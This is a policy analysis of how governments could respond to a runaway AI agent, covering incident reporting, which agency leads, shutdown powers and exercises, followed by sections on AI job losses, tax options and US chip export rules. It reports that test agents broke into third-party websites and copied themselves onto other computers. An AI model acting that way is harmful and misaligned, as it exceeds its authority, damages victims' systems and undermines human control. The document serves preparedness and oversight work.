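The White House has been working on this since October. Trump's new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed at its first meeting to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Its members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. But the group's reported charter includes the question of whether companies should be legally required to notify the government, according to Hindustan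 Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By 12 November, members were discussing national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA.

AI companies have received mixed signals about what will happen if they report security incidents. The task force first warned developers to report and fix incidents or face unspecified consequences. A month later, task force officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, perhaps longer, to encourage AI companies to report them. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* attributes this account to an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg.

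Leniency would encourage companies to report a breakout quickly, since a company that expects a lawsuit will consult its lawyers before calling an official. But it would also give companies less reason to prevent the next breakout. American aviation uses a compromise in which pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but get no protection for crimes or accidents. An AI version could protect a company that reports within two days and give no protection to one that waits 84.

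The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor for threats and share what they find, activities that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. That protection may disappear. CNA reported in November that the act would expire in December 2026.

### Which agency takes charge?

On Saturday morning, the company decides to call the government. Which agency should it call? For major cyber incidents, President Obama in 2016 assigned the FBI to investigate the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security to help the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to gather intelligence about the threat.

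This scheme is poorly suited to a runaway agent. The FBI looks for a culprit, but the cause may be only a test that went wrong. Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can help a hospital supplier fix a vulnerability in its network, but the government's civilian experts on how frontier models behave work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The National Security Agency, which chooses the models for Trump's voluntary cyber tests, would have other information about the model.

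One possible place to bring them together is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October and put under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Hindustan Times, Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, while the former AI adviser David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside.

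The White House has left CISA out of its public discussion of the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said that without CISA the task force could have trouble working with operators of critical infrastructure, which in the example include the hospitals that depend on the suppliers. CISA has worked with such organisations for years, whereas a task force created in October would first have to make contact with them.

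It is also unclear what Clayton could do. Senator Mark Warner welcomed his appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority the role carried or whether it would include reviewing advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies and has no general power to give orders to private companies. His group plans a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, with members from the Justice Department and the FTC. That could help with an investigation in the following weeks. On the Saturday morning, though, the president's staff would probably have to choose a lead department, and their choice might depend on which officials they could reach.

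### What could officials order the company to do?

When OpenAI learned about the agents in the Hugging Face attack, it moved to contain them itself. Most companies would probably do the same. A government needs legal powers for harder cases, where the company disputes that its model is responsible, fears losing customers or can no longer switch the model off.

Trump has said that officials can look for bad conduct in AI with the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". Government lawyers would have several older powers to choose from, but none of them fits well:

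| Power | What it might allow | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce can block foreign access to a model, as it briefly did with Anthropic's in June 2026 | Does little about a model that an American company runs for itself at home |
| Search warrant | With a judge's approval, the FBI can enter infected computers remotely and delete harmful code | Investigators must know what to look for, and the warrant doesn't reach computers abroad |
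| Court injunction | The FTC can ask a judge to stop an unfair or deceptive business practice | Takes days at best, and a failed internal test may not count |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The president can block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come at least in substantial part from abroad |
| Communications Act, section 706 | The president can take over or close communications facilities | The power over wired networks requires war or a threat of war, and its use on a data centre would be untested |

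The warrant is the most practical of these for dealing with a model that has copied itself onto other people's computers. In 2021 the FBI used one to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's email software, without asking the owners first. The FBI could remove copies of a model in a similar way if it could reliably recognise them.

It may be quicker for an official to ask the data centre's operator to cut off the AI company. Many AI companies rent computing power, and the operator's contract usually allows it to cut off a customer whose activity threatens security. This works only if the official knows which data centres are running the model and the AI company doesn't own them.

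Britain has a broader emergency power. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting health services, and existing law might not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers did not use this part of the act even during Covid. They could probably use it to make a data centre in Britain disconnect a model, but the regulations would not apply to servers in other countries.

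A law written for another purpose rarely includes a suitable way to appeal, so using one in an AI emergency can lead to complaints like LawAI's in the Anthropic case. A company that thinks an order is unlawful can also ask a judge to suspend it, and the government could spend the weekend arguing about whether the software counts as an export.

### What breaks when someone switches the model off?

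By Saturday evening someone proposes withdrawing the model completely, even from customers who have had no trouble with it. Whoever decides needs to know who those customers are.

The Pentagon may be one of them. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), its chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that over 1.2 million people were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for frontier AI, and that it had deployed more than 60,000 agents. He also said that a data platform linked to Maven, a system that helps commanders find and choose targets, had together with Maven enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. If the faulty model were part of such a system, either withdrawing it or leaving it running during a war could get people killed.

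Under the contract terms that Trump's June memorandum requires, a company that wanted to shut such a model down immediately might first have to find a Pentagon official with the authority to approve it.

Congress has given the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard method for assessing its AI systems and until January 2028 to finish assessing the major ones. "Major" means at least 500 users a year and excludes systems still in research or testing (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*), so a powerful model that a small team was trying out could escape assessment. The Hugging Face break-in and the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed all happened during tests.

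### When does normal service resume?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided for itself whether to pause training, and it needed no official's permission to resume. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their reports on the attack two days before that run restarted.

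That may have been the right date, but the company deciding whether it was safe to end the pause was also losing time and money from it. Before a withdrawn model returns, a government could ask the company to explain the cause, account for every copy of the agent, and have somebody outside the company repeat the original test with the fix in place. Government testers could repeat the test in days if they already had access to the model.

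Kupor has said the task force does not want to rely on companies' word. In an October interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards, while officials kept the ability to check and enforce compliance. That would suit a yearly review better than an emergency, when a hospital may want to know on a Sunday night whether it can turn its software back on. Officials may have to let some customers return before others. A hospital that uses the model to summarise notes, with a nurse checking each one, could resume earlier than a company whose agents have passwords to other firms' systems.

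### What do the public and other governments hear?

Officials would want to warn hospitals quickly, but an early statement may be wrong. Four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. A minister who had blamed a foreign government in the meantime would have had to withdraw the accusation. It would be safer for officials to begin by telling operators what to look for and when to expect more information, without naming a culprit.

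Some of the victims in the example are European, and their governments need the technical details as soon as the Americans have them to check their own networks. The Medicare case suggests that they could wait a long time. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States and Britain, so a warning could easily have reached it if anyone in those governments had known. Delay also makes the incident harder to investigate, since many organisations delete detailed access records after a few months. Warning China would be harder still, because its officials might mistake a runaway American agent for a deliberate attack.

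### Who is supposed to be preparing?

Five bodies often come up in this context, and none of them has a clear power to give a company emergency orders:

| Body | Its job | Staff and money | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate federal work on AI and advise Trump | The White House has released few details | None made public |
| AI Futures Steering Committee (Pentagon) | Prepare the armed forces for AI more advanced than today's | None of its own | None |
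| AI Litigation Task Force (Justice Department) | Challenge state AI laws in court | No figure in the order that created it | None, since it sues states |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models and develop standards | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under its old name | None. Companies give access voluntarily |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and research their risks | £100 million at its launch in 2023, as a task force | None. Companies give access voluntarily |

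The table shows the two testing institutes' initial funding, not their current funding. Both institutes would be useful early in a crisis because their staff know how to examine a model. The Justice Department's task force would be little help, since Trump created it solely to fight state laws. Federal prosecutors and the FBI would handle the break-in.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report to him. That period began on 15 October, when members adopted the charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, so the report is due by 12 February 2027. The group has commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, on biological and other dual-use risks, and on who controls models and is accountable for them. It will also look at existing statutes and possible steps by Congress, according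 to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. The report could therefore recommend a proper power to order a shutdown, though Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, has questioned whether the group will produce real protections or serve as public relations.

Congress created the Pentagon committee in section 1535 of the defence act it passed in December 2025. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services and several under-secretaries. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), calls for a policy on systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". In its strategy, the committee must also consider how people can override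 AI. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part of the report will be public. The committee ceases to exist at the end of 2027.

The law required the defence secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign, as of 30 June, that he had done so or that the committee had met. Stanley has a seat on the committee by law, but his statement to Congress six weeks after the deadline describes the department's AI plans at length without mentioning it. This is weak evidence, since his subject was technology already in use and the Pentagon had no duty to announce the committee. It may have met in private or started late. In March, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had asked the department for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. His letter, in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry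 Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), presents the committee as important for competition with China.

The law requires only one meeting every three months, so Basumallik and colleagues estimate that the committee might meet three or four times before its report is due. The committee has no staff of its own and its members already have demanding jobs, so it may leave the work to junior officers who can write a report but can't settle disputes between the services. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress use letters and hearings to keep the committee working through 2027.

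### What have studies and exercises found?

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and three co-authors, examines whether the US federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three threats: a system that escapes human control, foreign theft of a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Trump has since ended the reporting duty that Biden's executive order placed on AI companies, so officials now depend more on what companies choose to tell them.

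In June 2024, CISA ran the first federal tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry talked through their response. It held a second exercise that September and used both to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on what information companies should share and what the agency would do with it. The playbook is voluntary and deals mainly with attacks on AI systems rather than attacks by them, but it is the closest thing to a rehearsed procedure. This makes it harder to understand why the public plans for the Super Intelligence Force don't include CISA.

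RAND has run crisis games for higher-level decisions. In one, "Robot Insurgency", players acted as senior US national security officials during a wave of cyberattacks of uncertain origin. Their preferred response depended heavily on whether they believed a state, a criminal group or an AI acting alone was responsible. In July, even OpenAI took nine days to answer that question about its own agents, and real officials might have to act before they know. Games are an inexpensive way to discover that officials lack a legal power or telephone number they need, though they can't show how frightened or tired people would behave.

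Better preparation could save more than a day. Suppose the company in the example takes 10 hours to notice and confirm the problem, and its lawyers take another 8 to agree to report it. Reaching the right official takes 2 hours, choosing a lead department 12, drafting a lawful order 24 and carrying it out 4. That makes 60 hours, or from Friday night until Monday morning. If the government had named the lead department and drafted the order beforehand, those two steps might take 1 hour and 3 hours, and the total would fall to 28 hours.

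These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how long detection takes. If detection took nine days, as it did for OpenAI, instead of 10 hours, the total delay would be 266 hours. The same preparation would still save 32 hours, but that would be only 12% of the delay.

Governments therefore have a strong interest in how quickly companies notice their own agents misbehaving, and they could test this. A company's security team could secretly release a harmless agent that imitates a breakout, then measure how long colleagues take to spot it, trace it and call the government's emergency number. Officials would also learn whether anyone answers that number outside working hours.

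## What would have to be decided about jobs, taxes and income?

Officials could need years to establish that AI is replacing workers, and longer to agree on a law. Congress would have to decide who gets help, for how long, and who pays for it if fewer people earn taxable wages. So far, the evidence of lost work mainly concerns people in their early twenties, and economists disagree about how much of the loss AI caused.

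### Has AI reduced employment so far?

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which handles payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

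Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. For every 100 young people who held an exposed job in 2022, there are now 89, and there would be 110 if those jobs had kept pace. The shortfall is

1 − 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 19%

The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so the paper finds no economy-wide displacement. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in them did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Hiring fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and less where they use it as an assistant.

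The same paper also gives several reasons for scepticism. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference halved to 9 points after the researchers adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, with a standard error of 5.7. That estimate is compatible with no effect and with a loss of 19 points. The adjustment for education may remove part of the real effect, since AI is good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job. But employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*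 (2026), describes the results as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

### Is remote work the real cause?

Many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and a firm may not want to train a beginner it rarely sees. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested AI and remote work as competing explanations, using 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

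Others reach similar conclusions from different evidence. The New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, estimates that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. The economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out (OPB, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in remote occupations but no consistent harm among those exposed to AI (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young*, 2026). Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*.

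This doesn't settle whether remote work or AI caused the decline. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted their figures for remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the 18-point difference fell only to 15. The New York Fed's comparison also stops in 2024, and the gap in the payroll data has widened since. Remote work could have started the decline and AI could be prolonging it.

Graduate unemployment has not spiked. It was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to New York Fed figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). The job market is weak, but far better than it was in the spring of 2020. However, 42% of recent graduates were underemployed, meaning that their jobs don't normally need a degree, and this figure may better reflect their situation.

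The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI. Only 3.7% did in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, so AI is unlikely to have caused any rise in graduate unemployment before then. The figure had reached 22% by the summer of 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Part of the rise since 2023 comes from the wording, because the bureau broadened its question in between. The survey also counts a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has replaced its support desk with AI.

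This evidence is of limited use for predicting the effects of stronger systems. The data describe AI up to the middle of 2026, in an economy where most firms said they weren't using it. The ranking of occupations relies on ratings by GPT-4, a model from 2023. Experienced workers have been safe so far, perhaps because they know things nobody has written down, but an AI able to run a project for a month might learn those things on the job. A minister can't infer from the lack of layoffs so far that none will come, or from the 19% gap that older workers will be affected next.

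### Why the timing is difficult

RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Spread evenly, that is at most 1% a year, which the labour market could probably absorb. If it happened in three years, it would be 3 to 5% a year. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said at Yale in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, but that society should prepare for serious short-term disruption because people find it hard to adjust to fast change (Asianet Newsable, *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*). Even if AI eventually creates as many jobs as it destroys, the losses may come first, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) discusses.

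Governments are slow at this kind of work. When Covid arrived in 2020, Congress considered replacing each unemployed worker's lost wages, but many states' computers could not calculate the individual amounts. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week, which left many people with more than they had earned at work. The Senate Finance Committee (2024), whose leaders from both parties proposed repairs, said the pandemic had shown that unemployment insurance was hard for workers to get and vulnerable to fraud. Senator Ron Wyden, who chaired the committee in 2024, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), and in October 2026 he tried again with a bill that mentions AI. More than six years after Covid arrived, Congress is still discussing how to fix the system.

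If displacement never comes, a permanent programme built for it would waste money, which is why a trigger is attractive here.

### A worked tax example

Suppose a country taxes labour income at 25% and capital income, such as profits, interest and rent, at 15%. If workers receive 60% of national income, tax revenue is

0.60 × 25% + 0.40 × 15% = 21% of national income

Now suppose AI shifts income towards the owners of machines, and labour's share falls to 50%:

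0.50 × 25% + 0.50 × 15% = 20% of national income

National income has to grow by 5% to make up the loss, because 21 ÷ 20 = 1.05. The government could also keep its revenue at 21% without any growth by raising the tax on capital from 15% to 17%.

Growth of 5% makes up the treasury's lost revenue, but workers still earn an eighth less than before. They used to receive 60 out of every 100 units of income and now receive half of 105, or 52.5. If some of them claim benefits, the treasury is short of money again.

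Labour's share is falling. Barr said it was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, after decades between 60 and 65%. AI can't explain most of the decline, because it began in 2001 and some of it comes from measurement problems.

The risk to revenue depends on whether the economy grows as labour's share of income falls. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, that share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year, according to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, which is highly critical of the company. With the tax rates above, revenue would fall to 19.5% of income, but about six months of that growth would make up the loss. Nearly one in five knowledge workers would still be out of a job. The government would have the money to help them but would need a way to distribute it.

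### Where the federal government gets its money

In 2024, individual income taxes brought in about 49% of federal revenue, payroll taxes 35%, corporate income taxes 11%, and other sources such as customs and excise duties 5%, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Individual income tax also covers dividends and capital gains. RAND puts taxes on work alone at about two-thirds of federal revenue, close to the 15 points out of 21 in the example.

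Federal revenue also depends heavily on high earners. The top tenth pay 76% of individual income tax, or roughly a third of all federal revenue, and RAND expects AI to affect well-paid lawyers, analysts and programmers before lower-paid workers. It estimates that displacing a tenth of high earners would harm the budget about as much as a recession. The payroll evidence doesn't show this happening. The people missing out on work are in their early twenties and would have paid little income tax, so the treasury could easily miss the problem.

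RAND's researchers modelled a 10% loss of jobs in four extreme cases. Freedom Bunker's *Robo-cession* (2026) gives the changes in federal revenue, as a percentage of GDP:

| | AI companies charge monopoly prices | Competition makes AI cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find new jobs | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| They don't | −1.3 | −1.6 |

In the worst case, federal revenue would fall by nearly a tenth. Cheap AI would lower the price of everything that involves an accountant or a manager, so profits and tax receipts would shrink in dollars while the national debt stayed the same. In these results, whether people find new work matters far more than what AI costs.

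### The options compared

The costs below are rough estimates that assume a population of 335 million, benefits of $450 a week and average wage-insurance payments of $5,000 a year.

| Option | How it works | Cost | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | Pays people who lose a job for up to 52 weeks instead of 26 | $11.7 billion for every million people who draw all the extra weeks | An unemployment rate of 8.5%, as in Wyden's bill |
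| Wage insurance | Pays part of the difference when someone takes a worse-paid job | $5 billion a year per million people | More displaced workers taking large pay cuts |
| Retraining | Pays for courses, and sometimes living costs | Tens of billions over five years in current plans | Falling hiring in particular occupations |
| Taxes on capital or computing | Replaces revenue from wages | Raises money, but may discourage investment | A labour share below an agreed level for two years |
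| Public stake in AI companies | Gives the government or citizens shares | Existing shareholders lose up to half their holdings | Company value or sales above a threshold |
| Direct payments | Sends everyone the same amount | $335 billion for each $1,000 | A lasting fall in the share of adults in work |

### Longer benefits, and who would miss out

Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits, which states now largely run as they like. It would also provide a further 26 weeks of "transition wages" for people who retrain after losing their jobs to technology, and an allowance for jobseekers outside the ordinary system, such as gig workers (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

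The usual objection is that people search less hard for work while benefits last. Free Beacon's *Democrats Eye $46 Billion Welfare Spending Blowout to Combat AI ‘Dislocation’* quotes the economist Greg Mankiw's textbook on this point. The effect is real, but it matters less when jobs are scarce, which is when an unemployment trigger would operate. The objection is stronger if AI has permanently eliminated someone's occupation, because a year of benefits could delay a career change they have to make anyway.

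A bigger problem with the trigger is that the national unemployment rate might never reach 8.5% if AI mainly stops firms from hiring beginners. It has reached that level in only four downturns since the Second World War, though individual states reach it more often. Whatever the rate, a graduate who has never had a job can't claim ordinary unemployment insurance, so the jobseeker's allowance is the part of the bill that comes closest to addressing the harm in the payroll data.

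Paying the transition wages would also require someone to decide whether a worker lost her job to technology. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for people who lost work to imports, workers had to petition the Labor Department to certify the cause. Customs records show imports, but there may be no record of an employer replacing a departing clerk with software. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids the question by recommending stronger support for people who lose a job for any reason.

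Wyden's bill lapses on 3 January, but its prospects have improved because he is in line to chair the Finance Committee again and Schumer, a co-sponsor, will lead the majority. Congress can also pass many tax and spending measures through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, though Trump could still veto them.

### Wage insurance and retraining

Suppose a paralegal on $70,000 loses her job to AI and can find only a $50,000 one. Wage insurance that paid half the gap would give her $10,000 a year for a year or two. Unlike unemployment benefit, it starts when she goes back to work, so it encourages her to take the job. The trade programme included a small version for workers aged 50 and over. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people on either side of the age limit and found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and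 earned more in total. But that was in a labour market where other jobs were available. Wage insurance does nothing for someone who can't find work, and it may subsidise employers who pay badly. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* estimates the cost of a scheme to protect workers from disruption by AI.

Politicians like retraining more than the evidence justifies. A large randomised trial of the federal government's main programme found that offering people money for courses did little to raise their earnings over 30 months, although schemes that train people for particular local employers have done better. Equitable Growth (2026), a research organisation in Washington, says some past efforts to help displaced workers "did not live up to their promises". With AI, officials also have to guess which skills will still be worth teaching. If the length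 of the tasks AI can handle kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year course.

Two former Democratic officials, Gene Sperling and Jacob Leibenluft, have a $46 billion retraining plan, but its largest item would help firms keep workers rather than fund courses. It would provide $20 billion over five years to subsidise firms that avoid layoffs by moving staff to other work or shortening the week without cutting pay. This keeps people in jobs where their existing knowledge is useful, but some firms would take the subsidy for workers they had never intended to dismiss. Senator Mark Warner's proposed National Workforce Transition Fund also includes grants for employers that retain workers, according to Crowell & Moring.

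### Taxing capital or computing

An employer who pays someone $100,000 also owes $7,650 in payroll tax, but owes no similar tax on a $100,000 software subscription. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted by Gardels, calls this a tax penalty for hiring human beings. She wants higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, a tougher minimum tax on very profitable companies, and an excise tax on large data centres. Wyden's separate tax package would also tax data centres and end several tax breaks for their operators, including the one that lets them deduct the cost of equipment early.

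A tax on computing is a crude way to replace lost wages. It would tax a hospital's diagnostic model at the same rate as software that replaces call-centre workers. Operators could avoid it by building their next data centre abroad, and revenue would fall if models came to need less computing for the same work. A general tax on capital income is harder to avoid by changing technology, but it also applies to farms and shops that have nothing to do with AI, and investors may build less because of it. Cutting payroll tax would directly remove the penalty on employing people, but that tax pays for Social Security pensions, so Congress would have to find the money elsewhere.

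Labour's share of income was falling before AI, so a trigger based on it might go off for reasons unrelated to AI. That is tolerable for a tax meant to protect revenue, because the treasury loses the money whatever the cause.

### Should the public own half of the AI companies?

Senator Bernie Sanders' American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest American AI companies, which they would pay in shares. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). In Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he estimates that the shares were worth $7 trillion in June 2026. A seven-member commission, which the president would nominate from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, would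 vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. Paying out 5% a year would give each American

$7 trillion × 5% ÷ 335 million ≈ $1,045

Sanders compares this to Norway's oil fund and to Alaska's, which pays residents $1,000 to $2,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50 percent public ownership of American AI companies*. Both funds spread their money over thousands of investments, whereas his would hold shares in only one industry. He says the companies would bear any losses, which is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But if share prices halved, people who had come to count on $1,045 would get only about half of it. Unless the companies paid large dividends, the fund would also have to sell about $350 billion of shares a year to make the payments.

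Opponents would sue, arguing that taking half a company is confiscation. Founders might also expect the one-time tax to be repeated and start their next company in another country. And the government would regulate companies it half owned, so a commission that held back a dangerous model would reduce everyone's annual payment.

The idea still has more support across parties than most of the alternatives. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Sanders that he agreed with the aim but found 50% too extreme, and has proposed a 2.5% tax, also payable in shares. If levied once on the same companies, it would fund a payment of only about $52 a year. Vice President JD Vance says Trump supports giving Americans a stake and prefers this to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Republicans who like the idea mostly want voluntary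 transfers or accounts that individuals own, so they agree with Sanders more on the general idea than on his bill.

A stake is also the hardest option to postpone. Congress can extend benefits after jobs disappear, but by the time AI profits are large enough to justify taking shares, the owners will be richer and better able to block the move.

### Direct payments

Equal payments don't require proof of why someone lost a job, and they also reach graduates who have never had one. But they either replace little of the lost income or cost a great deal. A $1,045 dividend would replace less than 2% of a lost $60,000 salary, while $1,000 a month for everyone would cost about $4 trillion a year, or three-quarters of current federal revenue. Most of that money would go to people who still had jobs.

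In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) objects to the aim of a universal income as well as its cost. He thinks it was a way to accept permanently higher joblessness, and that the newer "AI dividends" do the same. He argues that governments should aim for full employment instead. That seems right for as long as people can do useful work that AI can't do more cheaply. If AI eventually did nearly everything better, a jobs policy would mean paying people to do work that nobody needed, and the case for sending them money would be much stronger.

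### What is worth doing under every forecast?

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI does not justify delaying help for workers. This argument is strongest for measures that would also help in an ordinary recession.

Better data come first, because every trigger in the table depends on them. The Sperling and Leibenluft plan includes $1 billion over five years for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* calls for using the notices that large employers must already file before mass layoffs, and for finding ways to give researchers more access to federal records. Layoff notices alone would miss the pattern in the ADP data, in which firms hire fewer people but don't dismiss more than usual. The government needs monthly hiring figures by age and occupation, but its present surveys either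 don't collect them or are too small to be reliable. For now, it depends on a private payroll company's data to track hiring of young workers.

A payment system that can expand quickly would be useful in a pandemic or a banking crisis even if AI progress stopped. States would need to calculate each person's benefit from their actual wages, check their identity quickly, and handle several times the usual number of claims. The federal government can already send the same amount to most households, as it did about two weeks after Congress approved the first Covid payments. Payments took longer to reach people whose bank details the tax authority did not have, many of whom were poor. Officials could find those people now and test the system with a one-dollar payment.

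## What would countries have to decide together or alone?

A government can repair its benefits system on its own, but it has much less say over how fast other countries' companies build stronger AI, or whether AI agents from abroad break into its networks. The United States and China matter most because their companies train nearly all the leading models. The two governments could race, limit each other's access to chips, warn each other about accidents, agree on a slower pace, or combine these choices. They are already racing and restricting trade while they talk about warnings.

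### Racing

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the American side of the AI talks and also argues for racing. He said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A country that races needs no promises from its rival, so it has no compliance to check, but it does have to know how big its lead is and stop the rival from stealing the models behind it.

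A lead could also allow time for caution. A company six months ahead could spend three months testing a model and still release it first. This is hard in practice because nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, and a domestic competitor may be only weeks behind.

Winning the AI race also doesn't protect a country from the models its own companies build. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A larger American lead over China would not have prevented that.

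### Limiting chips

The United States can restrict chip sales without China's consent, and chips are easier to track than ideas. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they can't import. It took effect three days later, on the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen.

Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company with its headquarters in China, or in another restricted country, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, then in a year they would perform

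750 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^25 operations

That is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model. The limit covers a single data centre or a group of data centres that share work, so a company could rent 700 chips at each of ten separate sites. Training one model across all ten would link them and exceed the limit, but running copies of a finished model at each site might not.

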